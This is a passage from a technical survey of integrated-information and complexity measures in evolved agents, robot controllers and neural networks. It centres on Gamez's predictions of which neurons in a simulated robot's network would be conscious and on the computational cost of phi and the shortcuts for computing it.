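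To tell them apart, Yaeger and his colleagues ran each simulation again with the same schedule of births and deaths, but let chance decide which agents bred and which died. In some circumstances complexity rose faster under natural selection than in the random version, so selection was driving the increase. This happened while the agents' behaviour was adapting to the world. In other circumstances selection held complexity steady. Yaeger argues that evolution always guides complexity but does not always increase it, because once agents have a good enough way of living, a more complicated network brings no advantage and may bring risks.

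Yaeger also found that increased complexity accompanied adaptive behaviour only when natural selection had produced the increase. Agents whose complexity rose through random change, or through an algorithm that selected for complexity directly, were no better at living in their world. This is nearly the opposite of the result with Sporns and Lungarella's arm, and I know of no experiment that explains the difference.

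The difference may come from the tasks. Almost any coordination between an arm and its sensors helps with reaching, but a Polyworld agent has to move towards food, and its activity can be complex in many ways that don't help it do that.

The other agents in the table are animats, simulated creatures whose networks consist of sensors, motors and a few units in between. These networks are small enough for researchers to calculate versions of phi, which nobody could do for Polyworld. Jeffrey Edlund and colleagues evolved animats over thousands of generations in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011). The animats had to pass through a series of walls, each with a door. A signal in each doorway showed the direction of the next door, but an animat could detect it only while standing in the doorway. To use the signal, the animat had to remember it and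 combine it with what its other sensors picked up on the way.

Integrated information rose with fitness along the line of descent, the chain of ancestors that leads to a successful animat. So did more conventional measures of information processing, such as how well the sensors predict the motors' next state. Edlund and colleagues suggest that integrated information may be the better indicator when a task needs memory. This is plausible because a remembered signal affects the motors long after it has disappeared from the sensors, so comparing sensors with motors will miss much of its effect.

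Nikhil Joshi, Tononi and Christof Koch (2013) found a looser relationship between complexity and fitness when they evolved animats over tens of thousands of generations to cross a maze. The minimum complexity an animat needed rose with its fitness, but animats could have much more than the minimum without doing any better. A low score therefore rules out high fitness in that maze, while a high score is little evidence of fitness. The networks that Tononi and Sporns bred for Φ in 2003 are an extreme case, since they had high scores and controlled nothing.

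Larissa Albantakis and colleagues (2014) varied the task instead. Each of their animats had two sensors, two motors and four hidden units. Blocks of different sizes fell towards the animats, which had to catch some sizes and avoid others. With two sensors, an animat couldn't detect a block's size or direction from a single reading, so it had to combine several. The researchers counted each network's concepts, which in the 2014 version of the theory are groups of units whose state constrains the network's past and future in a way that their parts don't. They also calculated how much information all the concepts generated together.

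Both quantities grew as the animats adapted. How much integrated information grew depended on the environment, above all on whether the animat had to remember a sequence of events. This agrees with Polyworld, where complexity levelled off once the agents were doing well enough. In both cases, evolution raised the scores about as far as was useful for the task. Animats also have very few units, so a network with several jobs must use the same units for all of them, which makes the units depend on one another. A larger network could give each job its own units and might do as well with a lower score.

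### Prediction in reservoir computers

Hanna Tolle, Andrea Luppi, Seth and Pedro Mediano (2026) tested the relationship in both directions within a single system. They trained reservoir computers to predict how a simulated environment would develop. These are networks with fixed, mostly random connections, where training changes only the connections that read out the result.

The researchers measured emergence, a relative of time-series Φ that estimates how much information a feature of the whole system gives about the future beyond what the units give one by one. Adjusting the reservoirs' general settings to improve prediction raised emergence, and adjusting them to increase emergence improved prediction. This held across different environments and kinds of wiring. Reservoirs with strong emergence nearly always predicted well, and in most environments, reservoirs that predicted well nearly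 always had strong emergence. Training on more data also increased emergence.

This result is closer to the one with the arm than to the one from Polyworld. That may be partly because the measure is based on how well the system's present predicts its future, whereas C(X) compares units at a single instant and has no such link to the task. The finding also concerns a later measure derived from phi, so it doesn't show that the 2003 or 2008 version would behave the same way.

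### From behaviour to consciousness

These studies are reasonable evidence that complexity aids adaptive behaviour, at least when a task requires an agent to combine or remember signals. They would be evidence about consciousness only if the behaviour goes with consciousness, which is doubtful for target fixation. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can look or point towards targets that they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. So the head-and-eye controllers' success at fixating targets isn't necessarily a sign of experience.

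The premise also fails because people can be conscious while doing very little. A dreaming person lies almost still, and someone watching a ball stays conscious when it stops moving. Roboto's transfer entropy fell to nothing when its ball stopped. If a measure follows task demands that closely, its correlation with behaviour counts against using it as a measure of conscious level.

Behaviour also can't distinguish between networks that act alike but differ in φ. Only one of Balduzzi and Tononi's two counting networks had any φ, but a robot would have moved in exactly the same way with either one controlling it.

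## How did Gamez predict which neurons in a robot's network would be conscious?

Gamez (2008), in *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, based his predictions on theories of consciousness instead of behaviour. As a doctoral student at the University of Essex, he built a spiking neural network to move a simulated robot's eye, and he recorded the network's activity. For each of three theories, including Tononi's, he then calculated which neurons would be conscious at each moment if the theory were true. Gamez (2010), in *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states of a spiking neural network*, presents the predictions from Tononi's theory and suggests applying the same approach to biological systems.

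### The robot and its network

The work was part of CRONOS, a project that Owen Holland and Tom Troscianko ran at Essex and Bristol with the stated aim of building a conscious robot. Holland, Rob Knight and Richard Newcombe made the physical robot, also called CRONOS, which had plastic bones copied from a human skeleton and motors that pulled on elastic cords in place of muscles. They also made SIMNOS, a physics simulation of the same body. Gamez used only SIMNOS because the software to link the network to the physical robot wasn't ready in time.

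Gamez placed SIMNOS in front of a red cube and a blue cube and locked everything except the eye, which could pan and tilt but see only one cube at a time. The network's task was to look at red things and avoid blue ones. It had 17,544 neurons and 698,625 connections, arranged in ten layers. He named each layer for its job and didn't intend the layers as models of particular brain areas.

| Layer | Neurons | Job |
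|---|---|---|
| Vision Input | 8,192 | receives spikes from the eye, red in one half and blue in the other |
| Red Sensorimotor | 4,096 | combines red input with delayed copies of eye commands |
| Blue Sensorimotor | 4,096 | does the same for blue |
| Emotion | 25 | starts firing when red arrives and stops when blue arrives |
| Inhibition | 25 | blocks Vision Input and Motor Output while it fires |
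| Motor Cortex | 400 | picks an eye position at random and holds it for a while |
| Motor Integration | 25 | has one neuron for each combination of five pan and five tilt positions |
| Eye Pan, Eye Tilt | 5 each | pass the chosen position on |
| Motor Output | 675 | sends commands to the muscles |

The network first had to learn what the eye would see in each position. Motor Cortex moved the eye at random for 50,000 one-millisecond time steps. Motor Integration also sent every command to the two sensorimotor layers with a delay of 11 steps, so that it arrived with the picture the movement had produced. A learning rule strengthened the command's connections to the sensorimotor neurons that were firing at that moment and weakened its connections to the others. After training, a command could make roughly the right sensorimotor neurons fire without input from the eye.

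When red is in view, Emotion fires, sustains its own firing through internal connections and silences Inhibition, so the eye works normally. When blue comes into view, Blue Sensorimotor shuts Emotion off. Inhibition, which receives constant noise, then starts firing and blocks both visual input from the eye and motor commands to it. Motor Cortex keeps selecting positions, and each one produces a predicted picture in the sensorimotor layers. Gamez calls this offline state "imagination". It ends when a predicted picture contains red, which restarts Emotion. Emotion then silences Inhibition, and the command reaches the eye.

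To check the predicted pictures, he disconnected the sensorimotor layers from Vision Input and compared their activity with what the eye was seeing. They matched reasonably well, although the predicted shapes were often too large and sometimes several appeared at once. He also measured behaviour in five pairs of runs of 100,000 steps each. The blue half of Vision Input was much less active in the trained network than in an untrained one with Emotion and Inhibition disabled.

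That result doesn't show that the eye spent much less time on the blue cube, because inhibition suppresses Vision Input directly and blue activity would fall even if the eye never moved. The eye stayed on the cube while the network searched for a better position, which often took more than 5,000 steps. Gamez concedes that a simple reflex, turning the eye from blue to a random place, might have worked just as well. He expects imagination to help more when there are many blue objects.

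Gamez also designed the network to be a plausible candidate for consciousness. Igor Aleksander, an influential machine consciousness researcher, had proposed five mechanisms as minimally necessary for it: depiction (representing a world that seems to be "out there"), imagination, attention, volition and emotion. Gamez built the network to include all five, so it was largely settled in advance that the network would count as conscious under Aleksander's theory, and only the details were open.

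### What does each neuron represent?

A description of an experience has to include what the experience is of. Gamez treated the firing of a single neuron as a mental state and looked for the features of the world that its firing was related to. The network used only a small part of its possible states during its normal task, so recording it then wouldn't have been enough. Instead, he took a layer whose meaning he knew, made a random 20% of its neurons fire at each step, and recorded about 10,000 steps with all other noise switched off.

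He then calculated the mutual information between each neuron in the noisy layer and each neuron in the layers that might respond to it. He compared their states at the same step and at several delays, and discarded values below 0.1 bits. A neuron that fires 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so no pair's mutual information could exceed that.

With noise in Vision Input and delays of up to five steps, the two sensorimotor layers scored close to 0.72. With noise in Motor Integration and delays of up to 12 steps, they scored highest at 12, which is the connection's 11-step delay plus one step for processing. The peaks occurred at the delays expected from the wiring, and the injected noise was the only source of spontaneous activity. Gamez argues that mutual information is a good guide to causal influence under these conditions, although in general it isn't.

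Surprisingly, the Emotion layer shared no mutual information above the threshold with Vision Input, although the whole design depends on red exciting the layer and blue silencing it. Gamez suggests that the layer's strong internal connections made its activity largely independent of its input from Red Sensorimotor.

The method may also have been unable to find the link. Each Emotion neuron receives about 4,096 connections from the sensorimotor layers, so one spot in the visual field has very little effect on it. If a neuron had 4,096 equally strong inputs, half red and half blue, and fired exactly when more red inputs than blue ones were active, its inputs would determine its state completely. Yet it would share only about 0.0001 bits with any one of them, a thousandth of the threshold, so a test that compares neurons in pairs would list it as representing nothing.

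### Fitting the phi calculation to a large network

To apply Tononi's theory, Gamez looked for the network's complexes with the 2003 procedure for capacity Φ. He made three changes to the procedure but kept its linear Gaussian model, so the calculation leaves out the spiking neurons' thresholds and delays.

Gamez made all negative weights positive because inhibitory connections transmit information just as excitatory ones do, and because positive and negative connections might otherwise partly cancel out. This change can destroy information. Suppose two neurons in part A each connect to both neurons in part B with equal strength. If one of the four connections is negative, one neuron in B receives the sum of A's signals and the other receives their difference, so B responds differently to each pattern of signals from A. If all four are positive, both neurons in B receive the same sum.

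He also normalised the weights differently. Tononi and Sporns had scaled each unit's incoming weights to total 0.5. That suits a comparison of different wiring patterns, but it would raise a unit's only incoming connection from 0.00001 to 0.5. Gamez instead multiplied every weight by one common factor, so that each neuron's incoming weights added up to less than 1. Weak connections therefore stayed weak relative to strong ones.

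His last change reduced memory use. Tononi and Sporns's code first calculates the covariance of the entire network and then extracts the parts it needs. For this network, the covariance table would have 17,544 rows and columns, or about 308 million entries, which was too large for his computers, so he built a separate, smaller table for each bipartition. This leaves out any influence that travels from one part to the other through neurons outside the set, which he assumed would be small. Barnett and colleagues objected to the same simplification in a fast formula for neural complexity.

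None of this made an exhaustive search possible. Gamez timed his code on sets of different sizes, predicted the total time for networks of up to 4,000 neurons, and extended the trend to his own network, which he estimated would take about 10^9000 years.

Counting the cases gives a check on the estimate of 10^9000. In any one calculation, each neuron is in part A, part B or neither, so there are 3^17,544 arrangements. Swapping A and B changes nothing, so half of these are duplicates and about 10^8370 cases remain. (For eight units, the same count, excluding cases where A or B is empty, gives the 3,025 bipartitions that Tononi and Sporns searched.) A computer handling a billion cases per second would need about 10^8354 years. The estimate is therefore hundreds of orders of magnitude too high, but the conclusion is the same.

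### Growing complexes from single neurons

The main shortcut, which Gamez developed with Newcombe, is to grow a complex outwards from one neuron:

1. Choose a neuron as the seed.
2. Add one or more neurons that have a connection to the set, and calculate the new Φ.
3. Keep the added neurons if Φ has risen, and remove them if it has fallen.
4. Repeat until no connected neuron raises Φ, then record the set as a complex.

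This avoids the vast number of sets of neurons that aren't connected to one another, but the result can depend on the order in which neurons join. Adding C before D might lower Φ even if adding D first would raise it. Some seeds kept growing for as long as he let them, so he capped the size of the sets, at 150 neurons for some layers. If many neurons in a row from the same group of connections failed to raise Φ, he stopped trying that group.

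Each step still requires finding the weakest link of the current set, and a set of 150 neurons can be cut in half in about 5 × 10^43 ways. Tononi and Sporns had suggested sampling 10,000 bipartitions of each size, but Gamez had to use far fewer. He also took them in a fixed order instead of at random, so they were probably very similar to one another. Missing the weakest link usually makes Φ too high, but it can also lower the final figure, because a wrong value at one step changes which neurons join at the next.

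Gamez also tried examining only cuts into equal halves, but he rejected this shortcut. Tononi and Sporns had suggested that the weakest link would usually be one of these cuts, and skipping the others could make the analysis ten times faster. But in one of his test runs, the weakest link was an equal cut only 40% of the time, and occasional mistakes had a large effect on the final complex.

To fill the gaps that the seeds left, he calculated Φ for whole layers and combinations of layers with up to 700 neurons in total. He calls these sets clusters, because he hadn't ruled out that a larger set containing them had a higher Φ.

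Gamez tested the seed method on six eight-unit networks from Tononi and Sporns's paper, including the one with a Φ of about 74 bits. It found the highest-Φ complex for every unit, and its Φ values closely matched the published graphs. It also identified a few false complexes, such as a pair of units with a Φ of 19.1 inside the 74-bit network, and missed one large complex that contained smaller ones with higher Φ. Neither error matters if the goal is only to find each neuron's highest-Φ complex.

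The validation was a weak test of the other approximations, however. For these tests Gamez raised the limits so that the code examined every bipartition, which is impossible for a set of 150 neurons. In four of the six networks, the main complex was the whole network, so the smaller tables could not have missed any influence from outside neurons. The tests therefore show that the code works and that growing from seeds is reasonable in tiny networks, but not how accurate the Φ values are in the large one.

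### The complexes in the robot's network

The analysis ran on two ordinary desktop computers. The 8,192 neurons in Vision Input took 4.5 days, while the 25 neurons in Inhibition took 3.5 days because the group grown from each one reached the size limit. Gamez then picked up to ten neurons from each layer and found the highest-Φ complex or cluster containing each one.

| Layer of the sampled neurons | Size of their highest-Φ set | Φ |
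|---|---|---|
| Emotion, Inhibition | 91 neurons (the main complex) | 103 |
| Vision Input, Red and Blue Sensorimotor | typically 29–31 neurons, always including some from Inhibition | 75–93 |
| Eye Tilt | 71–91 neurons | 80–103 |
| Eye Pan | 75–79 neurons for four of the five, a large cluster for the other | 84–102, and 59 |
| Motor Integration | 25–91 neurons for some, large clusters for others | 75–103, and 59 |
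| Motor Cortex | clusters of 425 or 435 neurons | 59 |
| Motor Output | 22 neurons from Inhibition | 57 |

The main complex contained all of Inhibition, most of Emotion and a few neurons from the visual, sensorimotor and motor layers. (The thesis is inconsistent about whether the sensorimotor neurons came from the red layer or the blue one.)

A layer's size had little to do with its Φ. Motor Cortex, with 400 neurons, had a Φ of only 17.9 by itself, while Inhibition, with 25, had 77.3. Gamez attributes this to Inhibition's connections with itself and its many strong connections to Vision Input and Motor Output. Every Inhibition neuron connects to every neuron in both of those layers, for a total of 221,675 connections, nearly a third of the network's total. These connections only inhibited other neurons in the robot, but in the linear model, with their signs reversed, they count as channels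 for information.

A more serious problem with the figure of 103 is that Gamez discarded some sets with a higher Φ because they hit the size limit. These sets grew from Motor Output, included Inhibition, and had reached a Φ of 129. By definition, any set with a Φ of 129 either is a complex or lies inside a larger set with higher Φ. If the value is accurate, the main complex must have a Φ of at least 129, and the 91-neuron set is only the highest-Φ set for which the search finished.

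The membership of the main complex is also partly arbitrary. The connections from Inhibition to Vision Input all have the same weight, but the main complex includes only a small selection of the Vision Input neurons. Gamez notes that a different selection might give a different complex with a similar Φ. If only the main complex is conscious, small differences in Φ would decide which spots in the visual field could contribute to experience.

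### From complexes to moments of experience

Capacity Φ is the same at every time step, so Gamez predicted which neurons were conscious at each moment by combining the fixed complexes with a recording of which neurons fired. Under his version of Tononi's theory, a firing neuron is conscious if it belongs to the main complex, and the amount of consciousness is the Φ of that complex. He also allowed for a second consciousness in any complex that had at least half the main complex's Φ and didn't overlap a complex with higher Φ, but he found none.

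Gamez's rule adds substantially to the theory because it makes consciousness depend on the neurons' firing. On Tononi's 2004 account, the network would have had the same amount of consciousness at every step of the recording.

He then wrote similar rules for two other theories. Aleksander's central requirement is depiction, which he links to neurons that respond to a combination of what the eye sees and where it is pointing. The rule gives each firing neuron the lower of its mutual information with Vision Input and with Motor Integration, rescaled so that the maximum is about 1. A neuron that responds strongly to vision but hardly at all to eye position therefore gets a low score.

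The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed 11 constraints on conscious experience and held that three are enough for a minimal form of it: a single coherent model of the world, an experienced "now", and a system that can't recognise its model as a model. Gamez used Φ to represent the coherent model, and membership of a complex that includes a self-exciting layer (Motor Cortex, Emotion or Inhibition) to represent the "now". He left out the third constraint because he had no way to measure it, and argued that he had no reason to think the network satisfied it less well than a brain does.

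The main recording covers time steps 13,100 to 14,004, about 0.9 seconds of simulated time. At the start, the eye sees nothing. A red object begins to appear in the top left corner at step 13,138 and moves in and out of view until step 13,503, when a blue object appears. Inhibition becomes active after step 13,520. Offline, the sensorimotor layers produce a blue shape at step 13,745 and a red one at step 13,945. The red shape restarts Emotion, and by step 13,966 the eye is looking at something red again.

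| | Tononi | Aleksander | Metzinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that could be conscious | Inhibition, most of Emotion, a few neurons elsewhere | Red and Blue Sensorimotor | nearly all |
| Content during the recording | none | red in the top left, occasional "imagined" blue | all active visual and eye-position information |
| Choosing an eye movement | unconscious | unconscious | conscious |
| Carrying it out | unconscious | conscious | conscious |

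Gamez's strangest prediction, based on Tononi's theory, is that the network would have been conscious without being conscious *of* anything. The only neurons from the main complex that fired during the recording were in the Emotion and Inhibition layers, and the noise test had not shown that either layer represented anything. That test could easily have missed a link between vision and Emotion. The prediction also leaves out Tononi's own account of the quality of experience, and Gamez acknowledges that using it might lead to different predictions.

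According to Aleksander's theory, the network would experience red and blue as part of an outside world, but it couldn't tell a real picture from a predicted one, because both consist of activity in the same conscious layers. Metzinger's rule excluded almost no neurons, because nearly every neuron's highest-Φ complex included a self-exciting layer. The map of predicted consciousness therefore looked much like a map of firing.

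Only a small part of the network was active during the recording. To find out which other neurons could be conscious if they fired, Gamez made a second recording of 100 steps. He disconnected the layers and injected 5% noise into each, then applied the same rules as if the activity had occurred in the connected network. The predictions from Tononi's theory now included the few members of the main complex in other layers. Those from Aleksander's theory varied across the sensorimotor layers, following the associations the network had learned between eye positions and colours.

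### One neuron at time step 13,194

At step 13,194, while the red object was moving in and out of view, neuron 120811 was firing. After rescaling, its mutual information was 0.99 with a neuron in Motor Integration and 1.01 with one in Vision Input. (Noise in the data produces values slightly above 1.) Only the sensorimotor layers shared information with both, so the neuron must have been in one of them, probably the red one. The highest-Φ complex it belonged to had a Φ of 75.1.

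This neuron scored 0 under Tononi's theory, because it was outside the main complex, and 0.99 under Aleksander's, which is nearly the maximum. Under Metzinger's it scored 75.1, the Φ of its complex. The scales are different, so 75.1 doesn't mean more consciousness than 0.99. But under Tononi's theory the neuron wasn't conscious at all, while under the other two it was.

Gamez recorded these results in XML, a format that labels each piece of data so that both people and programs can read it. There is one file per time step, with an entry for every firing neuron. Each entry contains:

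- the neuron's identification number
- the complex or cluster it belongs to, with its Φ
- the input and output neurons it shares information with
- a description of what those neurons respond to, in ordinary words and, where possible, in physical terms
- the prediction under each theory

He chose this format because ordinary descriptions of experience rely on the listener having had similar experiences. A robot whose camera responds to yellow light might not experience anything like human yellow, and we have no words for the experiences a system that detects X-rays might have. A physical description doesn't rely on shared experience, but it doesn't describe an experience either, so he included both kinds of description.

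The descriptions were coarse. For example, the entry for neuron 120811 lists its visual content as "Red / blue visual input" in words and 700/450 nm light in physical terms, because Gamez used one label for all of Vision Input. A reader would have to look up the neuron's position in the network to find out whether it stood for red or blue. Gamez admits that large XML files are almost impossible to read and suggests displaying the predicted experience in virtual reality instead.

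### A separate rating for likeness to a brain

Every entry also includes a rating of 0.43 (0.427 in the files) that doesn't come from any of the three theories. It covers properties that Gamez thinks no experiment could ever connect with consciousness, such as the material a system is made of. If a surgeon replaced part of someone's brain with a chip that did exactly the same job, the person would behave as before and report the same experiences, so neither an observer nor the patient could establish whether any consciousness had disappeared.

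He therefore made a scale that estimates how willing people would be to believe that a system is conscious, based on its similarity to a human brain. A system gets a weight between 0.1 and 1 for each property, and the scale multiplies the weights. The simulated network received 1 for its size and 1 for its biologically inspired structure of neurons. It received 0.55 for running more slowly than a brain and 0.55 because a few processors took turns simulating all the neurons. It received 0.1 for simulating the neurons in code and 0.1 for running on digital hardware. The product is about 0.003, and another weight of 0.1, for having no simulated molecules, reduces it to about 0.0003.

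That product put the network in position 111 of 192 on the list of possible machines. The rating of 0.427 matches the share of the list at or below that position, 82 out of 192, so it is a rank, not a 43% chance of consciousness or 43% of human consciousness. Gamez describes his choice of weights as subjective and somewhat arbitrary, and he had no survey data on what people believe. The scale is meant for machines that behave like a conscious being, so applying it here means pretending that the network does.

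### The limits that Gamez names

Gamez predicted where consciousness would be in the network but not how much there would be. He had hoped to say, for example, that the network had 5% of the consciousness of an average waking person. That would require knowing the Φ of a waking human brain, which he thought nobody had measured or even estimated. He compares this missing reference to the platinum bar that once defined the metre. Without such a reference, a Φ of 103 has no absolute meaning, and neither does a mutual information of 0.99 as a measure of depiction.

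He also doubts the rule that only the main complex is conscious. The network had many overlapping complexes with similar Φ, and he finds it arbitrary to pick one and call the rest unconscious. Several overlapping complexes might belong to a single consciousness, with strong links between Inhibition and each visual neuron but weak links among the visual neurons. He proposes drawing the boundary where Φ changes sharply from one complex to the next, but he didn't try it.

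The 2003 method does not account for complexes that may change while a network is running. Gamez would have preferred to calculate effective information from recordings of the network as it interacted with its surroundings, for example with transfer entropy. He also simplified by treating single neurons as mental states, and groups of neurons might have given different results. He left out neurons that represent the network's own internal states because he had no simple way to describe what they stand for.

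Testing the predictions would require comparing them with reports of conscious experience, which SIMNOS couldn't give. Gamez hoped that later robots would be able to. People can, but researchers can't inject noise into a human brain as the 2003 procedure requires, and scanners can't record all its neurons.

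## Can the measures be computed for networks of useful size?

Causal density can be computed for networks of useful size, within limits set mainly by the length of the recording. Phi can't be calculated exactly at that scale, and Gamez's estimate that a full search of his robot's network would take 10^9000 years is an extreme example of the problem. The table shows how the work grows with network size. It gives the number of regression coefficients for causal density, assuming the model uses ten past steps, and the number of cuts to examine or entropies to calculate for the other measures.

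| Measure | What it counts | 10 units | 20 units | 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_N | bipartitions of the whole network | 511 | 524,287 | 5.6 × 10^14 |
| C(X) | entropies | 11 | 21 | 51 |
| Φ (2003) | bipartitions of every subset | 28,501 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| φ (2008) | divisions of the whole system into any number of parts | 115,975 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^47 |
| Causal density | regression coefficients | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |

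A computer that handled a billion cuts per second would need about six and a half days to compute C_N for 50 units and about 11 million years to compute capacity Φ. Each added unit roughly doubles the work for C_N and triples it for Φ.

For each division, calculating state-based φ also means going through all the previous states the system could have been in, which the table doesn't account for. A system of 50 binary units has about 10^15 possible states.

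Computing causal density requires one regression per unit that includes the pasts of all units, plus one for each possible link from one unit to another. For 50 units, that makes 2,500 regressions, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes.

Even small networks require a lot of computation when there are many of them, as in evolution experiments. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) describes exact Φ as cumbersome to compute for 16 neurons when it is needed for every agent at every update of an evolving population, and as essentially infeasible above 24. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which can be divided in about 4.8 × 10^457 ways.

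*The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information* reports that finding the main complex of one simulated agent at one moment takes about 24 hours with a later version of phi. The study needed values for hundreds of moments in hundreds of replicates over hundreds of generations. Computing these values, at least a million in total, would take about 2,700 years or more on one machine.

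Sampling helps with C_N because C_N is built from averages, and a few thousand random subsets of each size usually give a good estimate of an average. It doesn't help much with phi, which depends on a minimum over cuts. Suppose a 50-unit network consists of two unconnected halves. Only one of the roughly 6.3 × 10^13 cuts into equal halves reveals this, so a random sample of 10,000 such cuts has about one chance in six billion of including it. Every other cut crosses some connections, so a researcher whose sample missed the right one would wrongly conclude that the network is integrated.

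### Liveliness

In 2011 Gamez and Aleksander proposed liveliness, a way to avoid cuts altogether. It uses the causal relationships between individual neurons to find the areas of a network where integration should be highest.

The term comes from Aleksander's earlier work on networks of logic units. An input to a unit is live if flipping that input alone would flip the unit's output. The 2008 paper uses three AND gates, each of which receives input from the other two. When all three are on, all six connections are live, because switching off either input of a gate would switch off the gate. When only one gate is on, two of the six are live. When all three are off, none are live, because turning on one input of an AND gate does nothing while the other is off.

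Testing a unit with ten inputs requires computing its output 11 times, so testing 1,000 such units takes 11,000 evaluations for each state of the network. The work grows in proportion to the number of connections. Computing state-based φ for the same network would require checking 2^1000 previous states.

The drawback is that the test considers one connection at a time. If both inputs to an OR gate are on, neither is live, although together they are why the gate is on. An input to an XOR gate is live in every state. The silent AND gates have no live connections, yet their silence generates 1 bit of information about the past.

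Gamez and Aleksander compared the two measures on a set of test networks. They found that liveliness was a reasonable approximation to state-based φ for some wiring patterns, and that it scaled far better to larger networks. But its accuracy can be checked only on networks small enough for φ to be computed, and Gamez (2014), in *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*, puts the practical limit of Tononi's algorithms at about 20 elements. Liveliness is meant for much larger networks. Since the agreement depended on the wiring, a researcher with a large network of an untested kind can't tell whether liveliness approximates φ well for it.

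### Phi from a recording

Adam Barrett and Seth removed a different obstacle in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*. The 2008 φ applies only to systems with discrete states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Brain signals usually meet neither condition, and the calculation doesn't extend to them in any obvious way. Continuous signals lack the maximum-entropy starting point it needs, and if the next state depends on several past steps, it's unclear which of them the researcher should randomise.

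Their solution was to use the states the system actually visits. Time-series Φ measures how much the system's present state reveals about its state τ steps earlier, minus what the parts reveal about their own pasts. For a cut into A and B:

Φ = MI(X_{t−τ} ; X_t) − MI(A_{t−τ} ; A_t) − MI(B_{t−τ} ; B_t)

X is the whole system, and Φ is the value at the weakest cut, as in the earlier versions. For the exchange pair with 10% errors, the pair's present state carries 1.06 bits of information about its previous state, and neither unit's present state carries any about its own previous state, so Φ is 1.06 bits. This matches the 2008 value because the pair visits all four of its states equally often. A network that stays silent for the whole recording scores zero, because there is no uncertainty about its past to reduce. Capacity Φ for the same network would still be whatever its wiring allows.

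If the signals are Gaussian, the formula needs only two tables, the covariances of the units at one moment and their covariances across the lag τ. Each mutual information is then:

MI(X_{t−τ} ; X_t) = ½ ln( |COV(X)| / |COV(X_{t−τ} | X_t)| )

The second determinant is that of the past's covariance given the present. For example, two linear units might drive each other with weight 0.5 from one step to the next, each with noise of variance 1. Each unit then has a variance of 4/3, and the two are uncorrelated at any one moment, so C_N is zero. Knowing the present reduces the variance of each unit's past to 1. The present state of the whole system therefore gives ½ ln(16/9), or 0.29 nats, of information about its past. Each unit's present state gives none about its own past, so Φ is 0.29 nats. For 50 units, the two covariance tables hold 3,775 different numbers, and a recording of moderate length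 is enough to estimate them.

For signals that aren't Gaussian, Barrett and Seth offer a second version based on the errors of linear regressions, which causal density also uses. It measures how much better the whole system predicts its earlier state than the parts predict theirs. The two versions are equal for Gaussian signals. Barrett and Seth also adapted the 2008 measure to continuous signals, and in most of their test cases the adapted measure agreed closely with the new one.

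The subtraction can make Φ negative when the parts carry the same information. When an error-free exchange pair alternates between 01 and 10, its present state carries 1 bit of information about its past, but each unit alone carries that same bit, so Φ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. The 2008 φ for this pair is 2 bits. Negative values of Φ have also occurred in brain data.

### Normalisation and the unit of measurement

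The search for the weakest cut still needs normalisation to avoid lopsided cuts. Barrett and Seth divide each cut's value by the entropy of whichever part has less, but the entropy of a continuous signal depends on the units it is recorded in.

Suppose that cutting one unit out of a four-unit network gives 0.10 nats, and the smaller part has 1.40 nats of entropy. The weakest cut into halves gives 0.18 nats, and the smaller part has 2.60 nats of entropy. Dividing by these entropies gives normalised values of 0.071 and 0.069. The cut into halves has the lower value, so Φ is 0.18. If the same voltages are recorded in a unit twice as large, the entropy of each signal falls by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the normalised values become 0.141 and 0.148. The other cut now has the lower value, so Φ falls to 0.10, although the network has not changed.

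With an even larger unit, the entropies become negative. Dividing by them then reverses the ranking of the cuts, so among cuts with similar entropies the search would pick the strongest link instead of the weakest. Scaling every signal to a variance of 1 would at least make results from different studies comparable, but it is only a convention.

Later variants of time-series Φ redefined the quantity to avoid negative values. *Measuring Integrated Information* compares several of them, all calculated from spontaneous activity. One, Φ*, is the accuracy lost in decoding the past from the present when the decoder treats the parts as disconnected.

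Some variants need more computation for each cut. Langer and Ay (2020), in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration*, describe Geometric Integrated Information, the distance between the system's actual statistics and the closest statistics of a system without cross-influences. It has no general formula, so it has to be approximated iteratively. The algorithm for their own measure can settle on a local minimum that isn't the global one, so they run it several times for each system.

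### Faster searches for the weakest link

The weakest cut, which divides a network into the two groups with the least mutual information between them, can be found exactly without checking every possible cut. Adding a unit to a large group increases the group's entropy by no more than adding it to a smaller group inside the large one. Because of this property, an algorithm that Maurice Queyranne published in 1998 can find the weakest cut in a network of n units after a number of evaluations on the order of n³. For 50 units that is about 125,000, instead of 5.6 × 10^14. Masafumi Oizumi, Jun Kitazono and others have applied the algorithm to phi.

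The same reasoning shortens the search for complexes. Suppose the weakest cut through the whole network carries 0.2 bits. Any subset with units on both sides of that cut can be divided along it into pieces that share at most 0.2 bits, so a subset that scores higher than the whole must lie entirely on one side. The researcher can therefore split the network at its weakest cut, then split each side the same way, and so on. For 50 units, this takes at most 49 searches for a weakest cut.

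The guarantee holds only for mutual information at a single moment, which doesn't detect the influence in the exchange pair. Time-series Φ lacks the diminishing-returns property in general, so the same algorithm might miss its weakest cut. Dividing by entropy also destroys the property, but without the division the search tends to return lopsided cuts. Researchers who want a fast and provably correct search therefore have to give up much of what distinguishes phi from C_N.

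A cruder shortcut is to skip the search and always split the network into single units, a division called the atomic partition. For a network of n units, the amount of computation then grows as about n² instead of with the number of possible divisions. In *A Temporal Estimate of Integrated Information for Intracranial Functional Connectivity*, Arsiwalla, Pacheco and colleagues (2018) used this shortcut on recordings from electrodes inside the brain of one epilepsy patient, who was moving through a virtual environment. They built 1,797 networks of 60 nodes, each from half a second of activity, and treated the correlations between electrodes as connection weights. The median Φ was 0.45 bits, compared with 0.41 for the same networks with their links shuffled, a small but statistically significant difference.

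Arsiwalla and colleagues justify the atomic partition as the one that captures the most information a network can integrate. But atomic Φ can't show whether the network is connected. Two unconnected exchange pairs have an atomic Φ of 2.12 bits, because the four units together generate 2.12 bits and no unit predicts itself. Their Φ is zero at the weakest cut, which separates the two pairs.

*Different Approximation Methods for Calculation of Integrated Information Coefficient in the Brain* compares three shortcuts on the regression version of time-series Φ, using recordings of neurons in animals that were learning a task. The researchers:

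- split the neurons into single units
- split them into communities with the Louvain method, which looks for groups with dense links inside and sparse links between
- kept only 15 neurons.

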